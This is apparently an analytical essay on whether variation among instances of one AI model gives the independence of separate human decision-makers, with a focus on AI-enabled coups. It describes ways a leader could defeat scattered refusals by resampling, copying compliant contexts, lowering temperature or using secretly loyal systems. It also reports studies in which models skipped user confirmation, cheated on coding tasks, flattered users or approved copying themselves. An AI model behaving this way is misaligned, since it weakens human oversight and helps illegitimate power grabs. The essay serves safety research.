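Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the baseline chosen for expected agreement can determine what one concludes from a measured correlation. Two students who both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree more often than their overall marks suggest, even without copying. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement in the data used by Kim and colleagues disappeared. For some pairs of models, the excess changed from strongly positive to slightly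 negative.

The choice of models also matters because researchers usually infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost vanished, because any question that all of those models failed looked hard. It reappeared when the researchers added other developers' models, some of which could answer those questions.

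They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, a sufficiently detailed baseline will make the models look independent. They don't conclude that all such correlation is an illusion, because in a larger and more varied collection of models they found clusters that matched the models' developers and families and that the type of question did not explain.

The excess correlation between copies of one model depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the model's own refusal probability for each request, the copies have no excess correlation, however alike they are. If it is the model's average refusal rate across requests, the correlation in the worked example is 0.80. Data from the copies alone can't show whether they all refuse a request because it is plainly harmful or because this model has an unusual objection to it.

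The effective number also depends on which requests the test includes. The table shows the effect of removing some requests from the worked example without changing how the model responds to the others.

| Requests included | Average refusal rate | Correlation | Ten instances count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| All except those always refused | 25% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Only those refused half the time | 50% | 0 | 10 |

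The last row looks like ten independent judges, but it describes ten tosses of one fair coin.

*RefusalBench* attributes only 2.2% of the variance in refusals to differences between individual prompts. This figure doesn't measure the correlation between copies of one model, because it pools many models and comes from an analysis that already allows for each prompt's topic and level of risk. A reader who took it for that correlation would wrongly conclude that ten instances count as about 8.3 independent decisions.

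The right baseline depends on what the person using it knows. A tester who has sampled a request many times can estimate its refusal probability and calculate the chance that every instance complies, without needing $\rho$. Someone who relies on instances to refuse untested requests doesn't know those probabilities, so they need the correlation over the whole range of requests.

Comparing copies with people requires another baseline, because people's decisions are correlated too. Almost everyone would refuse to help with a murder and agree to help with a shopping list, so ten people given both kinds of request would also count as fewer than ten independent decision-makers. A correlation of 0.80 between copies shows that they are less independent than people only if people given the same requests have a lower correlation.

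## How variation among samples compares with variation among people

To tell whether copies of one model are unusually alike, we need to know how much people differ and why. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examined this in their 2021 book *Noise*. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments. For example, if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong.

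Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Suppose one judge would give a burglar three years in prison and a fraudster five. A second judge would give them five and seven years. This judge is stricter in general, which is level noise. A third judge would give the burglar five years and the fraudster three. This judge is as strict on average as the first but ranks the two cases in the opposite order, which is pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might have given the burglar four years on another day. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

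In symbols, let $Y_{jco}$ be the sentence that judge $j$ gives in case $c$ on occasion $o$. Then

$$Y_{jco} = \mu_c + L_j + P_{jc} + O_{jco}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average sentence for the case across all judges, $L_j$ is the judge's general strictness, $P_{jc}$ is the judge's particular reaction to this case, and $O_{jco}$ is whatever happened to be different on the day. If these parts vary independently, the variance of the sentences for one case is

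$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_O^2$$

If the judges are instead fresh instances of one model, all with the same context, they have no lasting differences. They have the same general strictness and the same underlying reaction to each case, so $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are both zero. Any disagreement between them, however large, is occasion noise.

Different models, and instances with different system prompts, can show all three kinds of noise. In PowerBench, for example, Grok 4.3 refused far more requests than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is a difference in level. Seed 2.1 Turbo refused power grabs more often than control requests, and Nova 2 Lite did the opposite, which is a difference in pattern.

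Sibony argues in the interview that algorithms eliminate noise, because a machine has no moods and gives the same judgment until someone changes it. That is true of a fixed rule, but a language model sampled at an ordinary temperature still has occasion noise. Replacing many judges with one model would remove the other two kinds of noise, but it would also apply that model's strictness and peculiar reactions to every defendant. Errors that used to vary from judge to judge would then all go in the same direction, and Kahneman calls this kind of average error "bias". Sibony accepts that algorithms can be biased, but thinks they should be corrected rather than rejected.

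Occasion noise also differs between people and models, because a judge's bad mood can last all morning and affect several cases, whereas each new model instance starts from the same state. Instances no longer share a state well into long conversations, because their contexts have diverged.

### How steady people are when asked again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all from the UK, about six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five lives. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

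About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of almost two points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched between approving and disapproving of the act. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. Full reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and 54% of participants reversed themselves on at least one of the six dilemmas.

For each dilemma, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's first and second ratings, which averaged 0.66. A person's general strictness and particular reaction to the dilemma should carry over to the following week, while the influences of the day should not. The expected correlation is therefore

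$$r = \frac{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_P^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_O^2}$$

On this reading, about two thirds of the spread among people came from lasting differences between them, and one third was occasion noise. The split is approximate because people's memory of their first answers would raise the correlation, and careless answers would lower it.

The numerator is zero for fresh instances of one model with the same context. Suppose a researcher numbered 288 instances, asked each about the same dilemma, cleared their contexts and asked again. The instances that disapproved the first time would be no more likely than the others to disapprove the second time, even if the model's answers varied as much as people's. The high correlations between instances in the previous section came from differences between requests, and here the request stays the same.

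Most of the changes in people's ratings do not seem to have come from thinking or talking about the dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. Ratings changed for good reasons should have lasted, but the odds of a change between the second and third rounds were about three times as high for ratings that had already changed between the first two. People who reported changing their minds through reflection or discussion accounted for only 17% of the changed ratings.

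Much of this human variation therefore looks like the variation between samples from a model. Someone with no strong view on a dilemma gives one answer this week and another the next, much as a model with evenly split probabilities gives different answers from sample to sample. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that the experiment may exaggerate how changeable people are in real life, because participants may not take invented dilemmas very seriously.

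Choices between patients give similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled.

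On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly all the characteristics favoured the same patient. People who weighed more of the characteristics changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller experiments of the same kind, in which answers to controversial choices changed about 10% to 18% of the time.

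If someone departs from their usual answer 6% of the time, asking them twice will produce two different answers about 11% of the time. If they depart from it 20% of the time, the figure rises to 32%. Two runs of the same model disagreed on roughly 6% of the Reddit disputes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. The models may be steadier than people, but these figures can't establish that, because the cases were different and the models ran at a low temperature.

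Keswani and colleagues also looked for lasting change by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each characteristic. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. This could be due to fatigue or a clearer view of what they cared about, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which. A language model's parameters stay fixed between samples, so its repeated answers don't drift in this way.

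### How much people differ from one another

Professionals who are supposed to be interchangeable often disagree widely. *Noise* describes a study in which 208 criminal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on imprisonment in only three. In one case, the average recommended sentence was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years. Sibony reports in McKinsey Quarterly that when an investment firm gave its analysts identical information about a company, two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average.

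Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured disagreement about everyday moral conflicts. They used the same Reddit forum as van Nuenen and Sachdeva, but kept the verdicts of individual commenters instead of only the most popular one. The collection has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments (32 per dilemma) of whether the narrator's behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable.

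Two people chosen at random disagree 10% of the time when 95% of people share a view, 38% when 75% do, and 50% when people divide evenly. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas are spread almost uniformly from an even split to full agreement, which implies that two commenters would disagree about a third of the time.

This is a rough guide to how much people differ in general, because commenters on a public forum can read earlier replies, which may draw their verdicts together. The researchers also kept only the 7.2% of posts that a language model did not recognise as coming from the forum after rewording. The excluded posts may divide people more or less than the ones they kept. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models disagreed with each other on about 29% of disputes from the same forum, but they had five verdicts to choose from, which makes disagreement more likely.

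### One model compared with a crowd

Repeated samples from a model can be much more uniform than answers from a group of people. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 psychology experiments on GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, instead of human participants, running each about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.0. In six of the 14, the model gave almost the same answer every time to a question the analysis depended on, so there was too little variation to analyse. One of the six was the trolley problem, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save five. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions on which people differ as if they had one right answer.

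The uniform answers did not always reflect a stable view. When the model had to state its politics, it showed almost no occasion noise, calling itself conservative in 99.6% of runs. With the answer options in reverse order, however, it called itself liberal in 99.3% of runs. Its answers to questions about moral values leaned to the right with either order. Most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed.

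Russo and colleagues compared the spread of answers more directly, using ten models up to OpenAI's o3-mini. They sampled each model as many times as there were human judgments on a dilemma, at a temperature of 1. If $h$ is the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and $m$ is the share of the model's samples that did, the gap between them is

$$\Delta = |h - m|$$

The average gap between models and people was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Models matched people well where people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap for GPT models rose to 0.34, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

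If people split evenly and a model's split differs from theirs by 0.34, the model's samples divide 84 to 16. Two samples then disagree 27% of the time, compared with 50% for two people. Some of the measured gap is due to chance. With only 32 answers each from the model and from people, a model that reproduced an even split perfectly would still show an average gap of about 0.10. The gap also depends on which answer the majority favors, so a model that divides 90 to 10 where people divide 10 to 90 has a gap of 0.80 even though its spread is the same as theirs.

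A more basic problem with reading the result as a lack of variety is that the 32 human judgments come from different people, while the 32 samples come from one model with one prompt. The samples therefore contain only occasion noise, whereas the human judgments also contain level noise and pattern noise. A single commenter asked 32 times, with no memory of earlier answers, would probably also give mostly the same verdict. In the kidney experiments, people gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time on average. By that standard, a model that nearly always gives one verdict on a divisive dilemma behaves much like one person with a settled opinion.

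The uniformity still matters because so many people consult the same model. Someone who asks several friends about a difficult dilemma is likely to hear more than one view, while users who ask the same model will mostly get the same verdict. Russo and colleagues point out that people probably want advice most on dilemmas that divide opinion.

They also compared the reasons that models and people gave. Another model identified the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions by models and 35.2% of those by people. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, four times its share among people. The difference was smaller within single dilemmas, where normalized entropy, a measure of the values' variety, averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people.

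Adding lasting differences between the answers sometimes made them more like a crowd's. A panel that drew its answers from different models had an average gap of 0.22, smaller than that of any single model. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender did not help, and gave slightly worse results than the best GPT models did without such instructions. A more successful method gave the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn from those people usually mention on that topic. It improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's terms, these prompts add pattern noise that copies of one model would otherwise lack.

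Newer models seem at least as consistent. In Madur's test of five models from 2025 and 2026, each gave three matching verdicts on at least 93 of 100 scenarios. The test included no human answers, so it can't show whether the gap between models and people has grown or shrunk since o3-mini.

### Repetition in open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed study of uniformity, covers writing tasks, which don't call for a verdict. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as requests for a slogan or a product description, and chose 100 of them. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The main results cover 25 of the models.

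To compare answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0. For 79% of combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that people who keep reading such similar text may come to think more alike.

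These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request have to be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of randomly paired answers, most of which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too low. Randomly paired answers usually respond to different requests and so share no topic, whereas any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike.

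Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original answers of 43 models. They paired answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another that compared it to a thief. They identified the ideas both by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the text. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

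In the original study, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some repetition, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

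The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had the metaphors in the 43 models' answers labelled, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, so the answers are even more concentrated on one idea than the two groups suggest. The rest made many different comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested with newer models.

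Newer models are no less repetitive by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on the 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result.

The researchers tried five alternative prompts, one of which told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied, increasing the spread of their embeddings on most measures and topics. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be assigned an idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. About twice as many answers could not be classified, so some of the added variety may be in the wording alone.

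Neither study compared the models with people. A group of human writers might also favour the river metaphor for time, which people have used since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The evidence therefore shows that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than people would.

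Text similarity is also a poor guide to whether two answers agree on a moral question. Two replies to the man who questioned his girlfriend's tea could share nearly every sentence but reach opposite verdicts on whether he was wrong, and their embeddings would still be very close. A model can also word the same refusal differently enough to make the embeddings less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea, even for metaphors. A similarity score of 0.8 therefore can't be converted into a rate of agreement on verdicts or an effective number of independent decisions.

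## Whether the variation amounts to diversity among instances

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs other people to help or at least stand aside. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials carry out policy and workers keep the economy going, and some of them may refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint, because a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person.

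They have in mind systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and don't expect such systems to be blindly loyal by default. But such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, including unethical ones that later make a coup possible. In another, military robots learn to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority.

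Variation between instances might seem to restore the old constraint. A leader who replaced a million officials with a million instances, each of which sometimes refuses, would still meet a great many refusals. The argument that this would not help has four premises:

1. Needing many helpers limits a leader because the helpers differ from one another in lasting ways that the leader did not choose.
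2. Instances of one model share the same dispositions.
3. Differences that come from random sampling don't last.
4. Whoever deploys the instances largely sets the differences between their contexts.

If all four are true, a million instances of one model do not limit a leader the way a million separate helpers would, no matter how often their answers differ.

### Whether random refusals can stop a plan

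A person who refuses to join a plot still knows about it the next day, but an instance that refuses may leave no witness, because the operator can close it and delete its context. Unless someone outside the leader's control keeps the logs, the leader can keep asking new instances until enough agree, as in the earlier example of a plan with 20 helpers.

Random refusals are more useful when the leader gets only one attempt. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's thesis in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when everyone in the armed forces expects it to. One common tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait while nobody objects. If ten instances held those officers' jobs and each had an independent 20% chance of objecting, at least one would object 89% of the time.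 Even a chance objection could undermine the appearance of agreement, since the others would hear only that someone disagreed.

Leaders can dismiss officers they know to be disloyal, but they can't screen out objecting instances in the same way, because every replacement has the same 20% chance of objecting. A leader who controls the software has other remedies, such as lowering the temperature. If the objection depended on a single token with a probability of 20%, it would appear about 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.3.

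The leader can also find one instance that agrees and copy its context to all the others. If that context includes the reasoning behind the answer, most of the copies would probably agree too. This is an exception to the claim that sampling differences don't last. They last if someone saves them, and here the leader would choose to save the responses that agree.

Refusing to help may not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson points out that if 10% of a country's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis, the 10% could succeed. If an instance declines a request and then waits, refusal studies count that as a refusal, even though its inaction would help this plotter.

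Lasting differences among people also don't explain all the protection they provide. Davidson says that US military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so anyone planning a coup there faces a commitment that most of the helpers share. Where officials do differ, leaders can exploit this, for example by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists. The first premise is therefore too strong, because helpers who are all alike can still limit a leader if they are all willing to refuse and the leader can't change that.

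### What holds a model's dispositions

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that an AI agent can hold its goals and beliefs in the weights, in the current context or in an external memory. Two instances with the same weights might therefore have different goals. The claim that instances share their dispositions is easiest to defend if those dispositions are in the weights.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model, if any, would count as a mind. They take three answers seriously. A mind could be the model as it runs in a single conversation. It could be only the stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to one persona, a stable profile of values and traits such as the helpful assistant's. Or it could be the machinery inside the model that produces a persona, wherever that persona appears.

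On the last view, everyone who talks to a model's helpful assistant is talking to one mind with many branches. Beckmann and Butlin compare it to a character in the television series *Pantheon*, an engineer whose captors run several copies of his uploaded mind at once and wipe their memories each day. The branches can believe contradictory things because different users tell them different things.

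Beckmann and Butlin are interested in personas partly because models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, surprisingly also became malicious in unrelated conversations. They argue that the weights must already have contained a malicious persona, which the training activated. They find partial evidence for three stable personas: the assistant, the malicious one and one that claims to be conscious. If this is right, instances of one model can differ greatly because each takes on one of a few personas rather than developing its own.

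A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a conversation can hold a disposition too. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes later ones. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted some of the stored results for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% towards the assistant persona.

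When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered its average score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. This preliminary result from one fairly small model is evidence against the view that weights alone fix an instance's dispositions. Two instances with the same weights could have different dispositions for as long as their conversations lasted.

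Telling a model to play a character may not change it this deeply. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the persona more deeply did not refuse them. *MicroVerse* (2026), a paper on simulated societies of AI agents, similarly warns that a kind remark from an agent with a ruthless persona may come from the model's default character and not from anything the agent has learned. Costa and colleagues found that assigned personas had large effects on answers to moral questionnaires, but an operator who assigned a thousand personas might still get much the same refusals from all of them.

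In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) separates character from the question of which individual has it. Users sometimes feel that an unfamiliar piece of text is typical of Claude without knowing which model or conversation produced it, just as a listener can hear that a guitar solo sounds like David Gilmour even when someone else is playing. Loi has not tested whether people can still recognise text as typical of Claude after researchers remove the brand name and Claude's favourite phrases, but argues that if they can, the best explanation is that Claude has a real character.

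If Loi is right, separate individuals can have the same character, and one individual can change character. We therefore can't work out how many independent decisions a group of instances will make by counting minds. A thousand instances could be a thousand individuals who all decide the same way because they share a character, or branches of one mind that decide differently because they know different things.

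### Whether instances see each other as the same

Instances might also cooperate more readily if each regarded the others as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether training can change what a model regards as itself. They trained five open models separately on each of five meanings of the word "I", using 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs per meaning. The pairs stated what the model was and what would end it, but expressed no wishes or values.

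They then told each model about a deployment elsewhere with the same parameters, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was also the model itself. In another test, someone proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated model.

| What "I" refers to | Says the identical copy is "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
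|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| This running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

A small amount of training changed how the models viewed their copies. Models that identified with something a copy could share were much more willing to let a copy take their place. They also approved proposals to copy themselves 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the original models.

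The models chose between listed options in invented scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so these results don't show that such copies would carry out a plan together. Still, the last row of the table shows why separate identities don't guarantee different decisions. Models trained to identify with a single running process never called an identical copy "me". Every instance of such a model would regard itself as a separate individual because of the same training.

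### Instances with memory and long histories

Most studies of consistency test new instances, which have had no chance to diverge. An instance that works for months and keeps notes might develop lasting habits of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that agents may in the future acquire unique personalities as their memory systems improve.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They placed 50 agents, all running the same Qwen 3.5 model, in a simulated social network and ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. Each agent had a fixed persona and no assigned goal, and wrote its own memory.

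In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. It scored about 14 standard deviations from the other agents on a set of personality tests. They then gave its memory to other agents, which kept their own personas. Over 20 such pairs, this moved the recipient's scores about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, slightly further than giving it the authoritarian persona did. When the researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversations and restarted the simulation, each behaved like the other from its next turn.

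Memory can therefore matter as much as an assigned persona. But the borrowed notes came from an agent that the researchers had assigned an authoritarian persona, so the notes may have carried over that persona. The experiment doesn't show that agents which start out alike become different. Alisch and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Takata and colleagues in which initially similar agents did develop different measured personalities by interacting, but neither result concerns refusals.

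The repeated runs also suggest that starting conditions still have an effect after a long history. The agents' experiences differed from run to run, yet 32 of 37 measures of the network and its agents stayed stable. Pairs of agents that formed lasting ties in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, after allowing for how sociable each agent was. This recurrence appeared only in the main version of the experiment, but it suggests that an operator who chooses the starting personas can predict some of what follows.

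An instance can also change without developing a stable character. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tested three models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1) over a long series of social interactions. When the models had the full record of their earlier interactions as memory, they became less consistent, and some replies had nothing to do with the conversation. A more advanced memory method improved the results considerably. Instances that deteriorate in different ways will disagree more, but not because they hold different views.

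The best evidence on frontier models comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, a user told the model during a minor coding chore that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The model wrote a note about this, and a new instance received the note before a high-stakes task, such as changing payment details, where it should have checked with the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking about 80% of the time with a note, compared with less than 1% of the time when it had none. With a note, Claude Opus 4.7 did so 49% of the time on coding tasks and 58% of the time on everyday ones.

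These differences are large enough to compare with the effect of chance. Let $p_{ix}$ be the probability that instance $i$ acts without asking on task $x$, and let $\bar p_x$ be its average over instances. The share of the variation on the same task that comes from lasting differences between instances is

$$D = \frac{\operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{ix})]}{\operatorname{E}_x[\bar p_x(1-\bar p_x)]}$$

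For fresh instances with the same context, $D$ is zero, because all of their disagreement is occasion noise. Now suppose half of a group of Sonnet 4.6 instances have such a note. Those with the note act without asking 80% of the time, and those without it never do. The average is 0.40, the variance between instances is 0.4² = 0.16, and the total variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. $D$ is therefore 0.16/0.24, or two thirds.

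That is close to the share due to lasting differences between people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, although the match is partly a coincidence, since it depends on how many instances have the note. Instances of one model therefore do not share the same dispositions once they have different memories. In this experiment, memory alone determined whether an instance nearly always checked or usually didn't.

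These differences are harder to see as a source of good judgment. An automated review rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's original instruction. In another experiment, some users asked for kindness after a painful event, and others complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. With notes from the first group, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem when it was the weaker of two 55% of the time, up from 21%. With notes from the second, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without notes.

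Two instances with these different notes could disagree about the same work for months without either having learned anything about it that the other had missed. Some models may also be less affected by memory than others. Notes from ten sessions of legitimately updating outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's rate only rose from 18% to 19%.

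### Who sets the differences

A company that deploys a commercial model doesn't control most of the resulting context, because millions of customers tell the model different things. A leader who used AI systems to seize power would have more control, as both their operator and the person making the requests. The notes in the experiments by Liang and colleagues came from a user's ordinary, harmless requests. Similarly, a leader who often told AI staff to stop checking could end up with instances that no longer checked, long before the leader gave an illegal order.

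The leader could also read the instances' memories, delete inconvenient ones and make copies of an instance that had become especially obedient. Human staff are harder to control this way because they have families, former employers and private lives. The fourth premise is therefore strongest when the person making the dangerous request also runs the system, which is when the protection matters most.

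The concern that one person could write the context for many instances is weaker when several institutions run their own. The same person is unlikely to have written the context for instances at a court, a newspaper and an army, even if all three use the same model. Forethought recommends going further, with rules requiring militaries to buy AI systems from several providers and preventing any one person from directing enough of those systems to stage a coup.

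### One agent or many

Some people object to treating a billion copies of a model as one agent. A coup is difficult because the people taking part have to agree on a plan, keep it secret and hold on to power afterwards, and a vast number of AI systems would face similar coordination problems. On this view, talking about what "the AI" will do is as misleading as talking about what "the military" will do.

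Coordination might be easier for copies of a model than for people, because a developer can send the same update to every copy at once, and copies with nearly identical values would have less to argue about. But it wouldn't necessarily be automatic. Instances with the same values still need to know what the others are doing, and they may disagree about whether an order is lawful if they have seen different evidence.

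The objection is more convincing when the instances act on their own than when a person directs them. A leader who can message every instance, choose its context and assign its task has already solved most of the coordination problem, and the instances only need to follow instructions.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give a different argument that one system can contain many points of view. They are responding to the worry that if all employers use the same hiring algorithm, its mistakes will affect everyone. In their simulation with 1,000 job candidates, employers made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates of each candidate. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when all shared a single estimate.

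A system for handling dangerous requests could similarly send each request to several different reviewers and refuse if any of them objected. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining many algorithms is always practical, because someone still has to do the work that the separate ones would have done. With refusals, the person in charge may also want to remove a reviewer that objects, and removing one from a system they own is easier than silencing a separate organisation.

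They also show that identical decision-makers can benefit from different information. In another simulation, each person chose between two options with unknown payoffs and always picked the one with the better record so far. If everyone could see all past results, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. When people were divided into groups that saw only their own results, society identified the better option more often. Everyone followed the same rule, so the improvement came from keeping the groups' information separate. The simulation was not about refusals, but it suggests that instances of one model in separate institutions could notice things that a single pool would miss.

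### When uniform refusal protects better

Diversity among instances can make a harmful plan easier to carry out because some instances will help. Suppose 5% of a million instances would reliably help with an illegal plan and the rest would reliably refuse. A leader who needs 20 helpers could choose from 50,000, but would have none if every instance refused. A leader who needs half a million would fail either way. Uniform refusal therefore most clearly helps against plans that need few helpers, and Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

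Anthropic appears to want this kind of uniformity from Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage of Claude's constitution in which Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. If training made this refusal completely reliable, the instances would not differ on the question, and that uniformity would make the public safer.

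Current models are far from that point. The models in PowerBench refused, on average, fewer than a quarter of requests to help with power grabs, although some of those requests were modest.

Uniform refusal also fails all at once, because anyone who retrains the model or finds a prompt that defeats its refusals can make every instance comply. Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few systems that are secretly loyal to one person.

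Using several models reduces this risk only for some plans. Suppose three developers each build a model, and each model has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that would make it help with a coup. If the plotter needs all three models, the chance of success is 0.1%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 27%, compared with 10% with a single model. Real models tend to fail on the same things, so the true figures would probably be closer together. Buying from several providers therefore protects best when no single provider's systems could carry out the plan alone.

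### Three juries

Counting dissenting answers doesn't distinguish between kinds of variation, but a thought experiment can. Suppose a prosecutor wants to convict an innocent person and needs all twelve jurors to agree.

The first jury is twelve people chosen at random from a population in which 10% would always hold out against such a conviction. The chance that at least one holds out is $1-0.9^{12}$, or 72%. The second "jury" is one person whom the court asks twelve times, erasing the memory of each answer before asking again. This person has a 10% chance of holding out each time, so the chance of holding out at least once is also 72%.

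The difference between the two juries shows only when the court polls them more than once. In the first, anyone who held out before will hold out again, assuming nobody changes their mind. In the second, each round of twelve answers is a new draw. If the prosecutor can ask for ten rounds and needs only one to be unanimous, the second jury convicts 96% of the time, while the first still convicts 28% of the time.

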